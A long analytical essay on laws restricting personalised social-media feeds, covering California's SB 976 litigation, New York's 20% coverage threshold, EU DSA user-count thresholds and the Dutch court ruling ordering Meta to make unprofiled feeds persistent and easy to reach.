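The ruling on standing left individual companies free to sue for themselves. Meta, YouTube and TikTok filed separate complaints on 13 November 2025, as the Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban* (2025) reported. Google joined its subsidiary YouTube as a plaintiff.

Meta had to argue that the definition covered its products. Its complaint states that Facebook, Instagram and Threads meet every part of the definition and that none of the exceptions applies. Snap, by contrast, had been able to leave open whether the Arkansas law covered it while a trade group sued. A company that challenges the law in its own name will find it awkward to claim later that its feed was never covered, unless it has changed the feed since.

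Davila denied all three companies' requests for an injunction on 5 August 2026. He emphasised that the ruling was preliminary and that further evidence could change the outcome, but for now the state could enforce the feed provisions. YouTube also argued that the phrase "verified parent" was vague. Davila replied that "verify" has a plain meaning even if there are several ways to do it.

The companies then asked Davila to block enforcement while they appealed. Meta told the court that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila refused again on 21 August, writing that the companies had not shown they would "suffer irreparable harm" by complying in the meantime, as quoted in MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

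### Whether a personalised feed is speech

The companies said their feeds carried a message, which Davila summed up as "we think you will find this content interesting". He did not accept that this was an editorial judgement. The companies supplied the general message, but an algorithm chose the content by predicting each user's interests from their history. He called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Engineers had designed the system and set it to optimise for engagement or long-term satisfaction, but this made no difference to him because they had not decided what each user would see.

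The companies' main answer was that nobody can separate personalisation from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. Davila reviewed their descriptions of how they build feeds and concluded that the two can be separated. Moderation applies written standards to posts, usually before the system ranks them for anyone, and expresses a view that some material is bad. Meta removes hate speech for every user, but it can show someone a run of cat videos without its managers holding any view about cats. The recommender may also promote material that the company's standards disfavour, such as posts encouraging self-harm, which suggests that the two systems serve different purposes.

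A simplified formula makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a platform scores each post for Ana like this:

score = a(post) + b(Ana, post)

The first term, a, contains the company's judgements about the post itself, such as a penalty for dangerous stunts, and could include the post's average popularity. The second term, b, contains predictions based on Ana's history. SB 976 requires the platform to drop b for her but allows it to keep a, so the penalty still applies. This supports Davila's view that a law can restrict personalisation without affecting moderation. In real systems, a single neural network may produce the whole score instead of two separate terms, but the platform still controls which information it feeds in.

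The companies can accept all of that and still say that b is editorial. In its complaint, Meta compares its feeds to a newspaper that picks stories for local readers and to bookshops that sort their stock by category. It cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to tailor their sales pitches. Meta argues that if a speaker may use information about the audience to make a message more persuasive, a state cannot order Meta to arrange posts without regard to who will read them. Davila replied that the feeds, unlike the sales representatives in *Sorrell*, had no message to tailor.

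That reply is open to challenge. A bookseller who recommends a thriller to a regular customer is plainly speaking, even if she has no opinion of thrillers. The Supreme Court has also held, in a case about a parade, that speech doesn't need "a narrow, succinctly articulable message" to be protected. The best counter-argument is that the bookseller knows something about the book. A brief from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Davila quoted, argued that the platforms' algorithms "are designed to evaluate users, not messages". That does distinguish them from a human editor, but the argument weakens as recommender systems get better at analysing what a post says.

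The companies' strongest argument probably rests on the wording of *Moody*. As Meta points out, the Supreme Court described feeds that select and rank posts using "a user's expressed interests and past activities", and still said the First Amendment protects them. In the footnote, the Court set aside only feeds that respond *solely* to behaviour, "without any regard to independent content standards", and Facebook's feed applies such standards. Davila thought this read too much into *Moody*, because the Court was considering laws about moderation, and one moderation decision does not make everything else in a feed expressive. Both readings are plausible, and the Ninth Circuit avoided choosing between them in 2025.

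*California's “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups argue that the law violates teenagers' rights by keeping them from tools that recommend other users' speech. This argument doesn't depend on whether the algorithm's ranking is speech, because every post in the feed is somebody's protected speech even if the order of the posts expresses nothing.

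Davila had rejected a similar argument from the companies because minors can still find the same posts by searching. But YouTube alone hosts 20 billion videos, and a teenager who has never heard of a condition she has, or of a community she might join, won't search for it by name. The Act still allows feeds based on popularity or on the accounts she follows, and her parents can consent to the personalised one. It makes posts harder to discover but doesn't block any of them. The court therefore has to decide how much extra difficulty a state may impose on readers, which is a separate question from whether Meta is an editor.

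### What the appeal could change

Google, Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit in September 2026 to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). In the latest reported step in the appeal, California replied on 6 October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", in a filing quoted by MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

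If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Davila that these feeds are not expressive, states in the circuit could restrict them without satisfying the First Amendment's tests for limits on a platform's own speech. Legislators would then have good reason to define a feed by its use of personal data. EFF's argument about teenagers would remain unless the court also rejects it.

A finding that the feeds are expressive wouldn't necessarily invalidate the law. Meta wants strict scrutiny, but the 2025 panel has already rejected the argument that the commercial exclusion or the focus on social media makes the whole Act content-based. The court could apply the milder test for content-neutral laws, as the Eleventh Circuit did in upholding Florida's law for now. Davila has not ruled on whether the feed provisions would pass that test, because he decided that there was no protected expression.

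The court could also rule that some of the feeds are expressive and others are not, which Nelson's spectrum would support. Such a ruling would encourage platforms to add editorial rules to their ranking formulas, so that more of each score reflected the company's own standards. The definition would still cover such a feed, but the company would have a better argument that the state could not apply the law to it. No firm is known to have redesigned a feed for this purpose.

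The outcome will also affect a newer California law, AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to Meta, it bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s from 1 January 2027, which would partly fix the odd treatment of autoplay in SB 976. *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta sued over the new law on 4 November. Meta relies on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal statute that limits platforms' liability for what other people post. Meta could win under Section 230 without a court finding that feeds are speech, so a state could draft a constitutional definition and still be unable to use it.

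### What has changed for Californian minors

No one has published a reliable account of what Meta, TikTok or YouTube changed in Californian minors' feeds once the state could enforce the provisions. In its November complaint, Meta presents its own limits on teenagers' use as better than the state's, but Rijo notes that many of those limits appear in an August 2026 settlement with California. A visible change on Instagram might therefore result from the settlement rather than from SB 976.

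The Act required covered companies to report each year how many minors used their services and how many of those minors' parents had opted out of the restrictions. Those figures would have helped to show whether parents were making a considered choice or consenting out of habit. But Davila blocked the reporting requirement in 2024, and California did not appeal.

A firm can contest a feed law, circumvent its definition, comply minimally or breach the duty it imposes. So far, the record mainly shows firms contesting California's Act. Lawsuits by the companies and their trade group have removed the rules on notifications, annual reports and like counts, and their first appeal delayed the rest of the Act until at least September 2025, but the central definition and all seven exceptions are intact. There is no good public evidence of the other three responses, though they would be hard to detect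 without the annual reports or an independent test of minors' accounts.

Until the end of 2026, platforms can also avoid the duty more simply, because it applies only to users they actually know to be minors. A company that doesn't know Ana's age can lawfully give her the personalised feed. From 1 January 2027, it must treat her as a minor unless it has "reasonably determined" that she is an adult.

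## Setting a size threshold and counting towards it

California's Act applies only if an addictive feed is "a significant part" of a platform's service, but it doesn't quantify "significant". NetChoice argued in its 2024 complaint that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague, Courthouse News reported. New York's legislature used the same phrase in the SAFE for Kids Act, and the state's attorney general has since turned it into a number. With a number, a firm knows where the line is, but it usually has some choice about how to count towards it.

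### From "significant" to 20%

The New York State Senate's *Definitions*, the section of the Act that defines an addictive social media platform, sets no numerical threshold. In their findings in the New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023), the legislators explain that they meant to exclude services that offer addictive feeds as "ancillary features or add-ons", and services whose users spend a "relatively small portion of their time" on the feed. The second phrase suggests measuring time but doesn't specify how much time counts as small.

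Attorney General Letitia James released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect with the Act on 25 January 2027. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, a feed is significant if it takes up at least 20% of the time spent by monthly active users over any six-month period. James had already proposed the 20% figure in a September 2025 draft (ETCentric, *SAFE for Kids Act*, 2025), giving platforms about 16 months' notice before it takes effect.

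Law firms describe the test differently. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) gives the same measure but no period. Lowenstein Sandler refers to 20% of "user engagement" during a "selected" six months, while Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* refers to 20% of "user traffic interactions" over a rolling six months. Time is the best-supported reading, because it matches the legislature's findings and because NetChoice, which opposes the rules, also describes the test that way. A platform near the threshold could be covered under one version but not another.

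### Measuring a 50-minute day

Suppose a platform's users average 50 minutes a day on its app, which puts the law's 20% threshold at 10 minutes a day in the personalised feed. In spring they spend 9 minutes there (18%), so the platform is not covered. By autumn they spend 11 minutes there (22%), and this two-minute increase brings the platform under the law if it lasts six months.

Now suppose users tap videos in the feed and watch them on a separate page for an average of 3 minutes a day. The spring figure of 9 minutes left that time out. If those 3 minutes count as feed time, the platform was covered all along.

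| What the firm counts | Feed minutes | Total minutes | Share | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, scrolling only | 9 | 50 | 18% | No |
| Autumn, scrolling only | 11 | 50 | 22% | Yes |
| Spring, with videos opened from the feed | 12 | 50 | 24% | Yes |
| Autumn, after adding a popular chat function | 11 | 56 | 19.6% | No |

The statute's definition of a feed is some help with the third row. A feed is the part of a service in which multiple pieces of media, "either concurrently or sequentially", are selected for the user. If the user can swipe from the opened video to another one that the app has picked for her, the video page is plainly part of a feed because it shows media sequentially. If the page shows only the video she tapped and a button to go back, the firm can fairly argue that time spent there isn't time on the feed.

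In the last row, users spend as long in the feed as before, but six more minutes of chat make it a smaller share of their total time. This change involves no dispute about the feed. A company could get the same result by merging a messaging app into its video app, though no firm is known to have done so because of New York's rules.

Time in a feed of accounts the user follows also counts towards the total but not towards the 20%, because New York makes an exception for such feeds. (Unlike California's, New York's exception has no condition about autoplay.) So a platform that opened on the following feed by default would probably lower its share by reducing the time users spend in the feeds the law targets.

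Counting interactions instead of minutes would change the result again. A user can watch 36 fifteen-second clips in 9 minutes. If she taps or sends a message 64 times in the other 41 minutes, the feed accounts for 18% of her time but 36% of her interactions.

The feed's share of time also depends on how it is averaged across users. Suppose one user spends 90 minutes on the app, 9 of them in the feed, and another spends 10 minutes, 5 of them in the feed. Together they spend 14% of their time in the feed, but the average of their individual shares (10% and 50%) is 30%. "Time spent by monthly active users" more naturally means the pooled figure, which gives heavy users more weight.

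The choice of period also affects whether a platform is covered. Suppose the feed's share is 16% from January to March, 22% from April to September and 16% again until December. Both calendar half-years average 19%. Under a test that applies to any six months, as Inside Privacy describes, the platform would be covered because of its 22% share from April to September. A firm allowed to choose its own period could avoid coverage by using a calendar half-year.

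As the law firms describe it, the test also counts adults. If minors make up a tenth of users and spend 60% of their time in the feed, while adults spend 15%, the overall share is 19.5%, assuming the average minor and the average adult use the app for the same amount of time. The platform would fall outside a law written for children even though children spend most of their time on it in the feed. A threshold based on minors' time would fit the law's purpose better, but every platform would have to know which users are minors before it could tell whether the law applied.

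### Is the threshold measurable?

NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* calls the 20% test an "unmeasurable threshold" because no platform can know the figure in advance, which would let the attorney general decide afterwards who had broken the law. The objection holds for a new product or one near the threshold, but it is weak for an app whose users spend most of their time in the feed. ZwillGen simply advises companies to measure that time. New York at least specifies what must be proved, which Arkansas did not, although cases such as the opened video are still unclear.

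NetChoice sued in federal court in Manhattan on 23 November 2026 to block the rules. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), it mainly argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults who want to keep a personalised feed.

The 20% threshold may not carry over to New York's other laws. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), from the state's law on social media warning labels, also uses the phrase "significant part of the services", and applies it to autoplay and infinite scroll as well as feeds. It adopts the SAFE Act's definition of a feed but not the 20%, so a platform could know whether the SAFE Act covers it and still be unsure about the warning label law.

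### Small platforms and the cost of crossing the line

The rules also exempt small platforms. As Lowenstein Sandler describes the exemption, a platform qualifies if it has under 5 million monthly active users or under 20,000 users who are minors, unless minors are its "primary audience". Read literally, the "or" exempts a service with 50 million users if only 15,000 of them are minors, whereas "and" would cover it. A service that has never checked ages can only estimate how many of its users are minors. The exception also relies on "primary audience", the kind of term that the number was supposed to replace.

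The statute contains no such exemption, but it requires the attorney general to consider a platform's size and resources when setting the methods for checking ages, and lets her make exceptions.

A platform just above 20% has much more to do than one just below. Before providing a personalised feed, it must establish that each New York user is an adult or get a parent's consent. An accredited outside body must certify each age-checking method every year. Lowenstein Sandler lists the highest permitted rates for mistaking a minor for an adult, from 0.1% for children aged 7 or under to 15% for 17-year-olds. The method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it. The platform can't avoid this work by shutting out minors whose parents refuse consent. ZwillGen explains that it must still let them use the service without the feed.

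Each breach can cost up to $5,000, though the attorney general cannot sue until late July 2027, 180 days after the Act takes effect. So for a platform at 21%, cutting feed time by two percentage points may be worth more than any change to its age checks.

### Europe's 45 million users

The EU's threshold for a very large platform is 45 million average monthly active users, about a tenth of the EU's population. It is based on the number of users rather than the time they spend on the platform. Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates the platforms that reach the threshold.

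The Act calls these users "active recipients". For a platform, an active recipient is anyone who asks it to host something or who is exposed to what it hosts and displays. A person without an account who watches one video counts, and someone who uses both a phone and a laptop should count once. The recitals allow a firm to exclude bots if it can identify them without further tracking.

Since February 2023, platforms have had to publish their number of EU users at least every six months, averaged over the previous six months. Only micro and small enterprises are exempt. This helps the regulator because even a platform that believes it is below the threshold has to publish a figure. The Commission is not bound by that figure and may use any other information available to it. A designated platform keeps its status until it has been below 45 million users for a full year.

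The messaging app Telegram declared 41 million EU users in February 2024, below the 45 million threshold. In August 2024, according to the Financial Times, it gave no new number and said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The newspaper also reported that the Commission's research centre was examining whether the count was accurate. The Commission had not designated Telegram by the end of 2025, so its main supervisor under the Act was still the regulator in Belgium, where Telegram has its EU legal representative.

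The Act excludes private messages from its definition of an online platform, so only Telegram users who see public channels and open groups should count towards the 45 million threshold. Meta had to make the same kind of count for WhatsApp. It reported about 46.8 million users of WhatsApp's public channels in early 2025, and the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026. Telegram's count could be well below its total audience, so a figure of 41 million is not evidence of manipulation. It is grounds for an audit, though, because outsiders can't check how many Telegram users opened a public channel in a given month.

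### Zalando, Amazon and the limits of a favourable count

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, tried to count only part of its audience towards the threshold. It sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' listings make it an online platform under the Act. The Commission designated it in April 2023 on the basis of about 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued for about 31 million, which it calculated by multiplying its total audience by the outside sellers' share of sales by value.

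The EU's General Court rejected the argument in *Zalando v Commission* in September 2025. Under the Act, people count if they are exposed to information, whether or not they buy anything, and Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' listings from those who had not. The Commission was therefore entitled to count all 83 million.

A rough calculation shows why sales were a poor guide to how many visitors saw outside sellers' listings. Zalando's figures imply that these sellers made about 37% of sales. If they also had 37% of the listings, and each visitor saw a random selection, the chance that a visitor saw none of their listings would be 0.63 after one item and 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40 after two. So after two items, 60% of visitors, or about 50 million people, would have seen at least one, which is over the threshold. After ten items, 99% of visitors would have.

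The ruling also gives firms an incentive to record which users count towards the threshold. If a platform can't separate those users from the rest, the Commission may count them all, so a firm needs the data to prove a lower number.

Amazon did not dispute that its store had more than 45 million users, but argued that the threshold was unlawful, partly because a shop does not pose the risks to society that a social network does. In November 2025, the General Court held in *Amazon EU v Commission* that the legislature had wide discretion to treat size as a sign of risk and had made no obvious error, since a marketplace with that many users can expose a large part of the population to illegal products. Both companies said they would appeal.

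The two cases suggest that European courts will give legislatures wide freedom to choose a crude threshold, and will hold firms to the statute's definition of what counts towards it. Zalando, for example, would have had a better case if the Act had counted customers.

### Florida's two hours a day

Florida's HB 3 combines a count of people with a measure of time. A platform meets the test if, over the previous 12 months, at least 10% of its daily active users under 16 averaged two hours or more on it on the days they used it. The law defines daily active users as people in the United States who used the service on at least 80% of the days in that period (292 days in an ordinary year).

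That definition excludes most casual users before their time on the app is measured. Suppose a million under-16s open an app during the year, but only 200,000 do so on 292 days or more. The test then depends on whether 20,000 of them, or 2% of the original million, average two hours. A teenager who uses the app only on weekends, for five hours each Saturday and Sunday, doesn't count.

Unlike New York, Florida counts all time on the service, so a firm gains nothing by arguing over whether an opened video is part of the feed. Adding a chat function could even push the firm over the threshold. But the test requires the firm to know who is under 16, and a 13-year-old who registered as an adult won't be counted unless the firm corrects for this. Because of this test, YouTube was unsure whether HB 3 covered it.

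Meta's August 2026 settlement with 48 states could take Instagram outside Florida's HB 3. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the settlement sets a default limit for teenagers of two hours a day across all of Meta's platforms combined. Florida did not sign, but its test counts users nationwide. If most teenagers keep the default, few can average two hours on Instagram alone, so Instagram might no longer meet the test. It would be odd to call this circumvention, since the settlement requires the limit and Florida presumably wanted teenagers to spend less time on the platform. Meta is not known to have made this argument.

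### Evidence that firms gather below a line

The best evidence that firms adjust their size to a legal threshold comes from employment law. In France, many duties began at 50 employees, including setting up a works council and preparing a formal plan for large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses administrative data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

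Without a threshold, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, roughly following a power law. In the French data there were too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. The firms just below 50 were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would have grown if the law had not made the next employee so expensive. The researchers built a model in which more able managers run larger firms, and used it to estimate from this pattern that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

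The method needs thousands of firms, so that the ones near the line can be compared with the smooth curve. Only a few dozen platforms come anywhere near 45 million European users, and a single count of 41 million isn't a cluster. Firms also control their headcount more readily than their user numbers, since an employer can decide not to hire a fiftieth person, but a platform rarely wants to turn away its next million users. New York's threshold is closer to the French one, because a platform can change the share of time users spend on the feed by choosing which tab opens first.

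A headcount just under 50 may also reflect how the firm counts part-time staff, and a platform's user count just under a threshold raises the same doubt. A firm counts honestly if it chose its method before it knew the result and would keep that method if the result fell on the other side of the threshold. Different figures for the same audience are a warning sign, for example when a company gives advertisers a much higher figure than it gives the regulator. There may be a good explanation, since advertisers may also be paying to reach users of private chat.

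A platform can lower its count by making several defensible choices that all lean the same way. In New York, it might leave out opened videos, include every minute of chat and pick the calmest six months. Each choice could be honest, and a court could accept it. Recalculating the figure with each choice reversed would reveal the pattern. If the platform's method gives 18% and the alternatives give between 17% and 19%, the method hardly matters. If the alternatives give 24% or more, the platform falls outside the law only because of its method.

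Companies that deliberately cluster just below a threshold change the thing being measured. For example, the feed's share might rise for two years and then level off at 19% soon after James proposed the 20% line, just as the company made a redesign it can't otherwise explain. Internal messages about the threshold would be stronger evidence. Even then, whether the company circumvented the rule depends on what changed for users. A platform that moved teenagers to a chronological feed would have done what the legislature hoped for, but a platform that kept their feed as it was and added enough chat to dilute its share would have circumvented the rule.

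New York may find it hard to tell these apart. The record-keeping duties that Inside Privacy lists all concern age checks and apply to platforms that are already covered. A European platform below the threshold must still publish its count, but a New York platform at 19% may have no figure to publish unless the attorney general demands one.

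## Requiring an unprofiled feed: the European rule and the Meta case

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires any platform that the European Commission has designated as very large to offer at least one option without profiling for each of its recommender systems. Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed before this duty applied to them, but in October 2025 a Dutch court ruled that both were breaking the law. The option was hard to find on several screens, and it switched off whenever the user closed the app or moved to another part of it.

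### Where the option sits, how long it lasts and how good it is

Article 38 does not settle any of these three points. Read by itself, it would let a platform hide the option in a settings menu, reset the user's choice whenever she closed the app, and sort the alternative feed alphabetically, since none of this involves profiling. It also lets the platform keep the profiled feed as the default.

Under Article 27(3), a platform with several options for ordering information must let users select and change their "preferred option" at any time, and the control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service where the ordering happens. This duty applies to smaller platforms too, but only if they have more than one option. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to have a second one.

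Article 25 is more general and prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't mention feeds, but a platform that offers users a choice and then keeps pressing them until they give it up may be in breach.

The Act does not explicitly require the platform to remember a user's choice of feed, so how long that choice must last is a matter of interpretation. The Act is vaguest about how good the unprofiled feed must be. A court could use Article 25 against a feed made deliberately unpleasant, but a merely dull one would be hard to challenge.

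### What platforms offered and how many people used it

TikTok announced in August 2023 that European users would be able to turn off personalisation and see videos popular in their area and around the world instead. YouTube lets people turn off and delete their viewing history, which can leave them with a home page that recommends almost nothing. Both options avoid using the viewer's history, but only TikTok's is a reasonable substitute for the usual feed.

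Meta introduced its chronological feeds in March 2022, according to *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from the summons that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom served on the company. In the summons, the group contrasts Meta with X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava, whose settings, it says, last. Meta has pointed out that it announced a non-profiling option in 2023 in response to the Act, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*.

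Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. Facebook and Instagram had been subject to that duty for two years when Bits of Freedom sued, and the resets were still in place. An auditor can confirm that an option exists and works, but whether it is "easily" accessible is partly a legal judgement. Without guidance, an auditor has little to measure it against, and Fabbri notes in *Ineffective by design* that the Commission has not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3).

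There is little public evidence on how many users choose an unprofiled feed. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to a recommender system without profiling. Presumably platforms were not already giving it good figures. In the experiment on X described earlier, most participants were already using the default feed, but they were American volunteers, so the result is only a rough guide.

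Even an accurate uptake figure could overstate how much people use a chronological feed. Suppose 5% of a platform's users switch to it at least once a month, but the app keeps resetting their choice, so they spend only a tenth of their time there. The company could report uptake of 5%, although the feed would account for only 0.5% of all time spent on the platform, assuming those users spend as much time on it as everyone else. To judge whether the option works, a regulator should ask for the share of time as well as the share of users, and for how long each choice lasts.

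### The resets, the hidden setting and the missing functions

In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about Meta to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which supervises Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The Dutch government then fell, and an election was due on 29 October. Bits of Freedom decided that it could not wait for a decision on the complaint and brought summary proceedings in Amsterdam, a fast procedure that produces a provisional order.

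The summons made three main complaints about the apps.

The first was that they did not remember the user's choice. Someone who selected the chronological feed got the profiled one again after closing and reopening the app. Comments had a separate setting, which reset each time the user opened the comments on another post. Someone who opened Instagram eight times a day and read the comments under three posts each time would have had to choose 32 times a day to avoid profiling in both, 8 times for the feed and 24 for the comments.

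The setting was also hard to find. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that tapping it would reveal other feeds. On Facebook, users had to open a separate menu.

Finally, the chronological feed lacked direct messages and the overview of users' activity, so users had to return to the profiled feed to reach them. This may have been the strongest deterrent of the three, because someone who uses Instagram mainly to talk to friends would have to leave the chronological feed several times a day, even if she preferred it.

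### The ruling of 2 October 2025

The Amsterdam District Court ruled ten days after the hearing. It examined the apps screen by screen, as summarised in CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

| Screen | How users reached the non-profiled option | Accessible enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Switch from "For You" on the same screen | Yes |
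| Instagram home, Android | Hidden behind the logo | No |
| Instagram comments | Switch on the same screen | Yes |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Hidden behind a label or visible only after swiping | No |
| Facebook home | Through a separate menu | No |
| Facebook comments | Switch from "Most relevant" to "Latest" | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | No such option | No |

Facebook's home page and Instagram failed under Article 27(3) because they had an option but users could not reach it directly from the feed. Facebook Reels had a more basic problem: it lacked an option, which Article 38 requires for *each* recommender system. Meta could not rely on people's ability to search for videos, because a search page is not another version of the feed.

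The court then decided that a user's choice of feed must last. In passages that Fabbri quotes in translation, the judge reasoned that a user who moves to another section of the app has not made "a deliberate choice to undo that selection", and that making her choose "again and again" is incompatible with the text of Article 27(3). A literal reader could argue that Meta complied, since users were free to select the chronological feed "at any time", including immediately after a reset. The judge's reading is better because the article lets users select their "preferred option", and a user has hardly been able to do that if her selection disappears when she opens the comments.

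The resets also breached Article 25. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) sets out the reasoning. A user who seeks out and selects the chronological feed has probably thought about it, while the reset happens without any decision by her. If she has to repeat the choice every time she uses the app normally, she will plausibly tire of this and give up. The judge called this "choice fatigue" and classified the design as a dark pattern, a term that appears in the Act's recitals but not in Article 25. He did not need data on how many people had given up, which made the case quick to decide but also means that nobody has tested how much the resets reduced use of the chronological feed.

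The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices persist and to make the option easy to reach on the screens where it had not been. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully comply, up to €5 million.

### How long the change took

Meta objected that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should expire after the election, less than four weeks away. Fabbri points out that the two arguments together would have left no period in which Meta had to obey.

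The company was more successful on appeal, where it asked for more time. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed privacy and security testing, as well as approval from Apple and Google. It now expected to finish by 31 January 2026. Bits of Freedom proposed a temporary fix, but the judges thought this would save little time and carry much greater risks. On 28 October, the day before the election, they suspended enforcement until 31 December.

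Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. That was much sooner than Meta had first estimated but much later than the two weeks the trial judge had allowed, so both had misjudged how long the engineering would take. About 4% of users would not see the changes until mid-March because, according to Meta, engineers were still fixing bugs. According to the summons, Meta had about 9.9 million Dutch users on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram. If the 4% was spread evenly across both platforms, nearly 400,000 Facebook users were still waiting.

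Shortly before the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the Act, though it still disagreed with the finding and intended to contest it in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mainly with whether the case was urgent and how large the penalties should be. In its judgment of 10 March, it held that a claim to stop a continuing violation is urgent by nature, with or without an election.

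It also raised the ceiling on penalties from €5 million to €10 million, because Meta could reach the lower figure so quickly that it was too weak an incentive. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The €10 million is a limit, not a fine, and at €100,000 a day Meta would reach it after 100 days of non-compliance. Neither appeal judgment records that Meta has paid any of it.

Some penalties may still have accrued. Meta made the changes six days after the suspension ended, and the order penalises any failure to comply *fully*. Bits of Freedom could therefore argue that every day counted until the last 4% of users had the new interface. The total would then have reached the old €5 million ceiling on 19 February. Even €10 million is small compared with the fines regulators can impose under the Act, which go up to 6% of annual turnover, or nearly $10 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue.

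Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May 2026 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. That court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. Fabbri expects that a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the interface people have in the rest of the EU.

### What the courts left undecided

The courts left the profiled feed as the default, so Instagram users in the Netherlands who never change the setting still get it, which limits the ruling's effect. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, describes a right to set a chronological feed "as their default", which is accurate only for users who choose that feed.

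The courts also did not decide whether Meta may remove functions from the chronological feed. Bits of Freedom had described the missing direct messages but made no specific claim about them, so the trial judge made no order. The appeal court disregarded the point because the group had not corrected that omission. A platform could therefore argue that it may offer a worse app to people who refuse profiling, provided they can find the unprofiled feed and it stays on. Article 25 gives a court grounds to reject that argument, but no court has yet done so in this case.

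The trial judge refused to order pop-ups, further disclosures about how the ranking works, or a "Profiled" label on the relevant screens. On appeal, Bits of Freedom argued that the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure. The judges answered that it is a familiar symbol for a drop-down menu. A fairly discreet control can therefore count as "directly and easily accessible".

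Everything the courts decided is provisional. The appeal judges did not re-examine whether Meta had broken the Act, because Meta had withdrawn that part of its appeal. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by the groups behind the Irish complaint, claims that the judges confirmed Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct". In the English translation of the judgment, "(alleged)" precedes the corresponding phrase.

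### An option on paper

Meta did not circumvent the Act, because its feeds were recommender systems throughout and it never disputed that Facebook and Instagram were very large platforms. On most screens, its response looked like minimal compliance, but the court held that it breached the Act. Facebook Reels is a simpler case, because an app with no unprofiled option does not comply even minimally.

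Article 38 would probably not have been enough for the other screens, because a hidden chronological feed that keeps resetting is still an option without profiling. To reach that result, the court needed the direct-access requirement in Article 27(3) and the general ban in Article 25. A drafter who requires an alternative should therefore specify where users will find it and how long their choice lasts, instead of relying on a judge to infer the duration from the word "preferred". The drafter should also specify which functions must remain available, which the Dutch case left open.

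It is harder to say whether Meta meant to discourage people, and the court did not have to establish a motive. Meta introduced the chronological feeds before Article 38 applied, so it did not originally design the resets as a response to that article. But it kept the resets for two years after the duty took effect and did not agree to change them when Bits of Freedom complained.

### Who should enforce the rule

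Meta's main public objection was that the issue was one for the Commission and European regulators, "not for courts in individual countries", as quoted by Fabbri. It also said it was already in intensive discussions with the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*.

The objection has some force. If each of the EU's 27 countries can interpret "directly and easily accessible" for itself, one court may accept Instagram's small "v" and another reject it. A company would then have to build several versions of the same screen, which a single European regulation was supposed to prevent. This has already happened to some extent, since EDRi reports that Meta changed its apps only in the Netherlands. Meta could have avoided the difference by giving everyone in the EU the new interface, but the Dutch order did not require it to.

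The objection is legally weak, though. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and national courts routinely enforce such regulations. Article 82 of the Digital Services Act forbids them to contradict an existing Commission decision, a rule that would be pointless if they could not apply the Act. The Commission had taken no decision on Meta's feed options. The Dutch government said in a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the court had interpreted existing European rules and had not created a stricter Dutch one. Interviewed for *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom argued that courts, national regulators and the Commission have parallel powers and that none takes precedence.

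The practical reason for going to court was speed. Bits of Freedom got a ruling less than a month after it served the summons, while the complaint in Ireland took 13 months to lead to an investigation. However, any decision in Ireland could force changes across the EU.

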